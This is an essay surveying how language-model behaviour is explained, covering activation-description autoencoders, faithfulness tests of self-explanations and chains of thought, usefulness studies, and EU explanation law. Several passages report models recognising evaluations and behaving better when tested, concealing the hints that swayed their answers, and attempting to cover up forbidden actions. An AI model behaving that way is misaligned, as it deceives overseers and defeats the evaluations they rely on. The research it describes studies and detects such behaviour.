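In their best example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. The descriptions were useful even if some details were wrong, because the researchers could check their hypothesis against the data.

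Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The planned rhyme changed about half the time. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. They take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld think it shows only that the activation influences the choice, since adding the difference may work like adding a sentence to the prompt.

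The same disagreement applies to whether a model knows it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned it. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, so the measure responds to some difference between tests and normal use. That difference could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

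The verbalizer may also be guessing from the text. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, which a verbalizer could use to write a plausible description of what any model would be thinking. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts were the same for all three words, so the text could not reveal which one a model was hiding. The descriptions still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also recovered the secret word for most of its test models, but the method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting broader misbehaviour caused by narrow training.

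These tests work because someone planted the answer. An unplanned behaviour has no planted answer to check against, and Šekrst and Geld argue that the descriptions then have the same weakness as a model's own account of its reasoning. In both cases, they argue, training has produced text that accompanies a process, and readers take it for a report on that process.

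## Explanation as the reasons the model states

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and researchers call the reply a self-explanation. The model may write this explanation after the answer, or it may write out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which usually stay separate from the reply to the user.

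Self-explanations use concepts that people already have, so nobody needs to label thousands of features. They also work on models whose parameters are secret. They can describe interactions that a simple regression leaves out. For instance, a model might explain that an applicant's long experience would have made up for her missing degree if the job hadn't required a licence. A user who doesn't understand an explanation can ask another question.

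Most importantly, a self-explanation can be used to predict the model's behaviour. If the stated reason for rejecting a letter is a missing degree, the model should rate the same letter higher when a degree is added, and anyone who can run the model can check this. For this reason, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares self-explanations to the regressions LIME fits. Both are simple accounts of how a complicated model behaves near one input, and are good to the extent that they predict its behaviour.

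### Sarkar's objection

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model states for its output are not really explanations. The model writes them as it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another. A genuine explanation would draw on the parameters, activations or training data that produced the output, and the model cannot report this information if it has no access to it while writing. The problem remains even when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation.

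Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they supposedly describe. He illustrates their harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. Sarkar would still use such texts to make people think, for example as arguments for and against an answer, but with a notice that the model cannot explain its own behaviour.

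Contrary to what the objection assumes, a Transformer has some access to what produced O. While the model writes E, its attention heads still read keys and values computed from the question and from O, so some of the activations that led to O also influence E. Whether the model uses them to give an accurate report is an empirical question. Sarkar's argument shows only that an accurate report isn't guaranteed, not that one is impossible.

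His own examples of genuine explanations also include LIME and SHAP, which can explain a model from its inputs and outputs alone. If an account can qualify by matching the model's behaviour, a self-explanation can too. But LIME fits its coefficients to the model's outputs, whereas nothing forces a self-explanation to match the model's behaviour. Self-explanations therefore need testing more than surrogates do.

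The objection is weakest for a chain of thought, because the model takes this text as input when it computes the answer. The text is therefore part of the process, though it may still omit something that affected the answer.

### Inserting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers add something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models often followed the suggestion without mentioning it in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

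Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models, some of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer to be C. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second classifier searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

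| Hint | Answers switched | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

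The overall rate was 69.7% with the first classifier and 82.6% with the second. Their results differ most for the professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention the professor, write that it will check for itself, and still give the professor's answer. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. The choice of classifier also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve with the first classifier (68.3%) but top with the second (98.9%).

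With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the rates range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and are almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in 2025, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria were broader, so the increase is not good evidence of progress.

The hints may not have caused all of the switches. The sixth hint, which the table omits, added no text and only moved the target answer to first place, and 186 answers switched to it. If any small change to the prompt causes about that many switches, then about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row had nothing to do with the supposed earlier answer, and the model was right not to mention it. The model would then have acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the remaining switches, compared with 35.5% of all 650. The same correction raises the rate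 for the stolen answer key only from 79% to 84%.

The test also ignores false claims that the hint influenced the answer. It counts only cases where the answer switched, so a model that always blamed the hint would score 100%. The test also needs models that fall for hints, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that this weakness becomes rarer as models improve, which leaves little to measure. Results for planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for making chains of thought more faithful that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

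### Altering the written reasoning

Other tests alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then had the models answer. If the answer stays the same without the last two thirds of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need that part. If a wrong number in the second step leads to a wrong answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

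An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have stated the decisive step twice or may be able to work out the answer with or without the text. The model may also notice and correct an inserted mistake, which gives little evidence of how it uses reasoning without mistakes. In a variant of the test, Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) make the model unlearn a reasoning step, so that knowledge in its parameters cannot replace the missing text, and check whether its answer changes.

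A chain of thought can pass this test and still omit the most important cause. Suppose a model writes that a woman's experience is too narrow and rejects her, but would have called a man's identical record focused and accepted him. Removing the sentence about her experience changes the decision, so the reasoning passes the test, even though the model wrote that sentence because of her gender. The test also doesn't apply to explanations written after the answer, since changing them can't affect an answer the model has already given.

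### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures which concepts influence a model's answers and compares them with the concepts its explanations mention. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 was given two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100 runs. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age, but never gender.

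To apply this idea to whole datasets, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept removed or replaced. The model under study answered every version 50 times. The effect of a concept C in question x is the causal concept effect for a single text, with the other concepts held fixed, but it measures the change in the whole distribution of answers:

CE(x, C) = average over the edits of Σ P′(y) log[ P′(y) / P(y) ].

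Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over the possible answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. Swapping the nurses' genders gives a divergence of 0.42.

Fifty answers are a small sample, and random differences between samples always look like an effect because the divergence cannot be negative. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities with a logistic regression,

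log[ P(y) / P(y₀) ] = α + βI,

where y₀ is a reference answer and I is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. Each question and answer has its own α, and each edit and answer its own β. The regression is hierarchical, which means that the coefficients also inform one another. Every β for a concept in category K, such as social identity, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_K, which the data determine. If identity concepts have small effects in most questions, the estimate of σ_K is small, and the model treats an isolated large difference partly as noise. The mean of zero lets gender favour one answer in one question and the opposite answer in another.

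The explanation-implied effect EE of a concept C is the share of the model's explanations for the original question that present C as having influenced the answer. GPT-4o identifies the concepts that each explanation presents this way.

Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts. Most questions have fewer than ten concepts, so Matton and colleagues again pool information across questions. They rescale CE and EE to have the same spread, so that the slope of a regression of EE on CE equals the correlation. They then estimate the slopes for all questions together around a common mean, and use that mean as the dataset's score.

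One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to answer who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, mentioned | GPT-4o: effect, mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
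| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| **Faithfulness** | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. The two GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the question, but when the question no longer mentioned the men's wealth, both models frequently chose the man who asked for help. So the mention of wealth contributed to their refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues found this pattern in many questions and attribute it to safety training.

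The table also shows the weaknesses of correlation as a measure. GPT-3.5 gets a high score even though it almost never mentions wealth, which had a substantial effect. Claude's three effects are identical to two decimal places, so its score of 0.45 must come largely from pooling and tiny differences between the effects. For GPT-4o, the plain correlation of the published numbers is −0.50, and pooling changes it to −0.34.

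| Dataset score (90% credible interval) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias questions | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exam questions | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that the oldest model gives the most faithful explanations, but with 30 questions per dataset, the intervals overlap too much to establish this. Their paper gives better evidence that individual explanations omit influential factors. In a medical question about a young woman with signs of anorexia, all of Claude's explanations mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answers, but none mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32).

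Here too, changing one concept at a time misses redundancy, so a sensible explanation that cites two symptoms looks unfaithful if either would have been enough for the diagnosis. The edits can also produce medically inconsistent cases, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found when it applied the method to records of breast cancer patients.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output from the input and the explanation, which is easy if the explanation reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

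In February 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the second version to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who quit and moral dilemmas. The changed inputs were mostly other real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids impossible patients. Five smaller language models served as observers. Each predicted the answer to the related question first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the normalised simulatability gain,

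NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, and 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8 is 36%. The last column below shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All observers wrong |
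|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had positive gains. The gain increased with size among the Qwen models but not among the proprietary ones, and more reasoning before the answer helped little.

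The study calls the cases in the last column highly misleading. That label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require that any observer would have been right without the explanation, but it fits some cases. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

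The average gain for moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, so observers did much worse after reading its explanations. On the income questions, changes in education made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that the failures mostly reflect the models' difficulty in putting the relevant considerations into words, not an attempt to hide bias.

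An explanation can improve observers' predictions without reporting anything private to the model. The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take this drop as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the substitutes still gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Much of the benefit may come from reminding observers what usually matters in such cases. The explanations also corrected the observers' tendency to predict too many changes of answer. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

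*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem with familiar tabular data. An observer who knows medicine can often predict a competent model's diagnosis by working out the correct one, so a good score may reflect knowledge of the task more than of the model. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without explanations removes part of this effect, but not the part that comes from what an explanation teaches the observer about the task.

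Karvonen and colleagues avoid familiar tasks by looking for unexpected behaviour, mainly in real conversations. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and tested whether explanations help an observer predict which edits change the model's behaviour. Self-explanations from models trained to give them helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read the network's activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, did not help observers.

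These results are compatible with the positive one. A patient's cholesterol is a plausible reason for a diagnosis of heart disease, and probably a real one, so a model that gives the usual reasons will often be right. The usual reasons are less likely to help when the model's behaviour is strange, which is when people most need an explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access. They trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model's own explanation may therefore be better than another model's only when the other model has not been trained on data about it.

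### Disagreement between the tests

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same self-explanations with two faithfulness metrics. The rankings often differed substantially, with different explanations rated the most faithful.

The larger studies also disagree. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought and about 28.6% of their final replies. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. This suggests that people should read the chain of thought, but in the simulatability study, the explanations written for users gave observers a larger gain than the chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. The two results concern different texts, since nobody had asked Young's models to explain themselves in the reply.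 Length also affects the two measures differently, because a longer text is more likely to mention a given hint but makes the main reasons harder to find.

Subject matter is another example. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the smallest gains on moral dilemmas and described this as consistent with the results of Matton and colleagues. But Matton and colleagues' scores are higher for social bias than for medicine in all three models. These scores don't support the claimed agreement, though they are only weak evidence of a contradiction because the intervals are wide and the two studies used different models.

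These tests can disagree because they measure different things. A hint test measures whether the model mentions one known cause, and truncation measures whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. The correlation in "Walk the Talk?" concerns the relative importance of concepts, and simulatability measures what a particular observer learns. Averaging the results into a single faithfulness score would therefore make little sense.

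### Answers that vary from run to run

A model can answer the same question differently each time, which complicates all these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run therefore cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the model's answers worse, so the answer given with an explanation may not be the one the user wanted explained.

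Random variation accounts for only part of the failures. In the simulatability study, an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved an NSG of 78%, compared with the actual 36%. A perfectly faithful explanation would also include the fact that the answer could have been different, but the researchers never saw a model mention this.

Variation also makes it unclear what there is to explain. GPT-3.5 chose the 26-year-old woman for the nursing job in 74 runs out of 100, but with the candidates' genders swapped, it chose the 26-year-old in only 30 out of 100. These counts don't establish whether gender was decisive in any particular one of the 74 runs. If the model would also have chosen the 26-year-old as a woman in all 30 of the swapped runs, gender was decisive in 44 of the 74, or 59%. If the two groups of runs overlap as little as possible, it was decisive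 in 70, or 95%. More runs would make both percentages more precise but would not show which is right, so this is a failure of identification. An analyst could use the same random numbers for both versions, but the result would then depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

Matton and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the probabilities of the model's answers instead of any single answer. Always picking the most likely token also avoids it, but most users never use a model that runs this way. Neither method explains why a particular applicant was not chosen.

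A chain of thought adds a step between the question and the answer. In one run, when the woman was the younger candidate, GPT-3.5 wrote that the younger candidate might have more energy for the job, and chose her. After the swap, when she was the older candidate, it wrote that the older candidate had more experience, and chose her again. Each text may well have led to its answer, so both could pass a truncation test. But gender may still be why the model favored youth in the first run and experience in the second.

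## Explanation as what helps a person with a task

People ask for explanations because they have something to do, and on this view a good explanation helps them do it. For example, a doctor has to decide whether to follow a suggested diagnosis, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether an appeal is worth the trouble. A complete list of a language model's parameters and activations is perfectly faithful, but it is not a good explanation in this sense because nobody can use it.

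The definition lets researchers compare very different explanations. Regressions, circuits and chains of thought are used to answer different questions, but researchers can show each to a group of doctors and count the correct diagnoses, without knowing the model's "true reasoning". The value of an explanation is then its average treatment effect on correct decisions, and researchers can identify this effect by randomizing who sees the explanation.

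Explanations can increase users' trust in a model without helping them make better decisions. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, users accept 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 8 wrong answers, so they make 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept all 80 right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so they accept 96 answers instead of 88 but still make 80 + 4 = 84 correct decisions.

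### What people want to know when they ask why

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He thought researchers in his field mostly relied on their intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although other fields had studied the question for decades.

One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and often don't state the alternative. Suppose an applicant gets 50 points from the model that gives every letter 50 points and adds 10 for a degree. If she asks why she didn't get 60, the answer is that she has no degree. If she asks why she didn't get 0, the answer is that every letter gets 50. Both answers are true, but the second doesn't help someone asking the first question. The alternative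 is like the comparison group used to measure a treatment effect.

Explanations are also selective. An event has many causes, but people name one or two, usually the unusual ones. A fire investigator mentions the cigarette and leaves out the oxygen. Explanations are social too, so a considerate speaker leaves out what the listener already knows.

This view conflicts with some tests of faithfulness. If a model diagnoses a heart attack mainly from chest pain, a cardiologist may prefer to hear only about the unusual blood test. The correlation that Matton and colleagues compute would be lower for that explanation, because it omits the most influential concept. But Miller describes how people explain things to each other, including their biases, and developers needn't copy all of it, because a model that always names the cause its listener expects will sound right even when it is wrong.

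### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sort evaluations by how closely they resemble actual use.

| Level | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts, such as doctors | They do their real task with the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | They do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output |
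| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers compute a proxy, such as the number of rules in the explanation |

From top to bottom, the evaluations become less expensive and provide weaker evidence. A proxy is most convincing after studies with people have shown that it correlates with what helps them. Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that the system works, as with machines that sort mail by postcode.

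Who takes part also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a lay reader may find convincing while a doctor notices flawed reasoning. A rating from one group is therefore weak evidence of how the other would fare.

### Well-written explanations and worse decisions

Language models can turn a table of attributions into a few plain sentences, and readers tend to like the result. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examines what raises the ratings of such texts. The texts explained programs that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and language models only wrote the explanations. The researchers used four forecasting programs, three attribution conditions (SHAP, LIME or none), three language models and eight prompt styles. After some exclusions, this gave 660 texts about forecasts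 for three weeks.

Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged each text on a scale from 1 to 5. The table leaves out one forecasting program, which never came with attributions.

| What the writer received | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME attributions | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP attributions | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| No attributions | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

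Only the difference in expert relevance was statistically significant, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation in that score. A writer without attributions saw the input values but not which of them had driven the forecast. It could still write something sensible about winter heating, and the judges found that just as helpful. Lukassen and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the attributions, so it is unclear what the judges were scoring for accuracy when there were none.

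The choice of writer model mattered far more than anything else, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked first. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and language models tend to rate texts from their own family higher. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this problem for GPT-4o, which also had a judge from its own family, but not for Llama-3, which had none.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations go with better decisions, using the best-rated setup from the earlier study. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts for 60 weeks. The same two models then stood in for lay readers and made 2,730 judgements. As in the earlier study, no people took part. The simulated readers saw the input values and SHAP attributions in every condition below, so the comparison isolates the effect of the written text.

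| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

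None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the text has no effect. In the third row, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.79 to 2.37, so the text might more than double the odds of a correct answer. The results are also noisy. Readers apparently had the same information in both experiments in the first two rows, yet their accuracy with the text differed by almost nine points, more than any of the gains.

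Estimating the error may also be the wrong task, because an explanation of why a forecast came out high contains little information about how wrong the forecast is. A reader who always chose the most common of the four size bands would have been right in 29 of the 60 weeks, or 48.3%, which is higher than every result in the first two rows. The third task, a version of simulatability, is a fairer test.

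As for trust, the readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second experiment, the text raised it from 3.81 to 3.95, and a text written for a different week raised it to 3.90, which was not significantly different. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence whatever the text says. Ellen Langer and colleagues found a similar effect in people in a 1978 experiment, where people let a stranger go first at a photocopier almost as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. But in Lukassen and colleagues' first experiment, adding the text to the same data made no significant difference to confidence, and in the other three, confidence hardly changed. The finding about trust therefore rests on one experiment out of five, and on language models' ratings of their own confidence.

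The result in the last row is much firmer. The researchers falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low for winter weeks and too high for summer ones, and reran the forecast and the attributions. The writers then described the new attributions as if nothing were wrong, and readers caught half as many of the bad forecasts. The researchers describe these texts as faithful to the attributions, so the harm did not come from false statements about the forecasting program.

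Both studies belong to the lowest level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, although the tasks in the second imitate those of the middle level. Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that language models reproduce people's broad judgements of explanations but are less reliable at checking numbers, which these tasks require. They also cite experiments with people on older kinds of explanation. In one, explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations and did not improve how well person and machine performed together. In another, people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. These results agree with the new ones and are better evidence of how explanations affect people.

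### Explanations as something to act on

*From Plausible to Actionable* draws a different lesson from such results, arguing that researchers should judge a model's self-explanations by actionability, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. It suggests that a language model can translate technical explanations for people who cannot read them or supply arguments to someone making a decision, and that several models can argue for different positions while people deliberate. In medicine, for example, the model would list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor.

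The position paper calls actionability a complement to faithfulness and holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But it also recommends treating self-explanations as arguments to examine rather than as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. These claims are hard to reconcile without considering what the person is acting on. A doctor who reads that a high white cell count points to an infection can check the count and knows whether the inference is sound. She needs the argument to be true of the patient, even if the model reached its conclusion another way. A developer who retrains the model after reading that it relied on the white cell count needs that statement to be true of the model.

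The paper reports no experiment. For decision support, it proposes comparing accuracy, calibration, time and workload with and without the explanations, which is the randomised comparison described above with more outcomes measured. For lay readers, it relies more on their own assessments of quality and usefulness. The photocopier example is a reason to treat those assessments with caution.

### The practical turn in interpretability

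Some researchers who set out to reverse-engineer networks have also begun to judge their work by its results on tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

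Their account of sparse autoencoders best explains the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from testing predictions that could fail. For instance, they expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

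Nanda and colleagues now start from a "proxy task" that stands in for a problem with future models. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and their colleagues try to find it. This tests understanding against a known answer, so it is stricter than the proxies at Doshi-Velez and Kim's lowest level, which measure only properties of the explanation.

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team didn't need to know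 how the model recognises a test, but they did need to know that the subtraction removed the recognition and didn't simply make the model behave worse. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a chain of thought, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to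 cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision.

Judging explanations by how well they help with a task may favour explanations that no person reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their natural language autoencoders to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data. This is good evidence that the autoencoders' descriptions contain usable information. A human auditor might not benefit as much, because an agent can read thousands of descriptions and discard the false ones.

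### What the law requires as an explanation

Lawmakers want explanations to help a person understand a decision about her and perhaps contest it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. These include hiring, so an employer who scores application letters with a language model could be covered.

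The article leaves open how much the employer must reveal about the model. An employer could tell an applicant, "The system scored your letter below our threshold, and our recruiters read only letters above it." This describes the system's role but doesn't explain the low score. A court may have to decide whether the main elements of the decision include the reasons for the score.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed several sections. Article 86 is not in any of these sections, so it has presumably applied since August. However, the postponed rules for classifying the systems in Annex III as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so an applicant may find it difficult to rely on Article 86 before then.

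Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets this as a reference to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On that reading, Article 86 would matter mostly where a person makes the final decision using a system's output.

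The EU Court of Justice interpreted the older right on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

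In the terms used for language models, the court regards a description of the mechanism as insufficient and a causal effect as potentially sufficient. The explanation it suggests is also contrastive in Miller's sense. The law requires the explanation to be both useful and, to a degree, faithful to what the company actually did with the data, so an intelligible and satisfying account of some other procedure would not meet the requirement.

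### Useful but false

Critics of the practical view can point to Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, in which random highlighting helps users even though every display is false about the model. If an explanation only has to help, then both the highlighting and a warning light are good explanations, although most people would say that neither explains anything.

Defenders can reply that how false an explanation can be and still help depends on the task. Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman because of her postcode, and the lender tells her to pay off her credit card. The advice may improve her finances, but if her task is to get the loan, it fails, because the model will reject her for her postcode again. Anyone who has to predict or change a model's output needs an explanation that is right about that output, at least for the cases in question. By this argument, the random highlighting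 shows only that catching errors doesn't require an accurate explanation.

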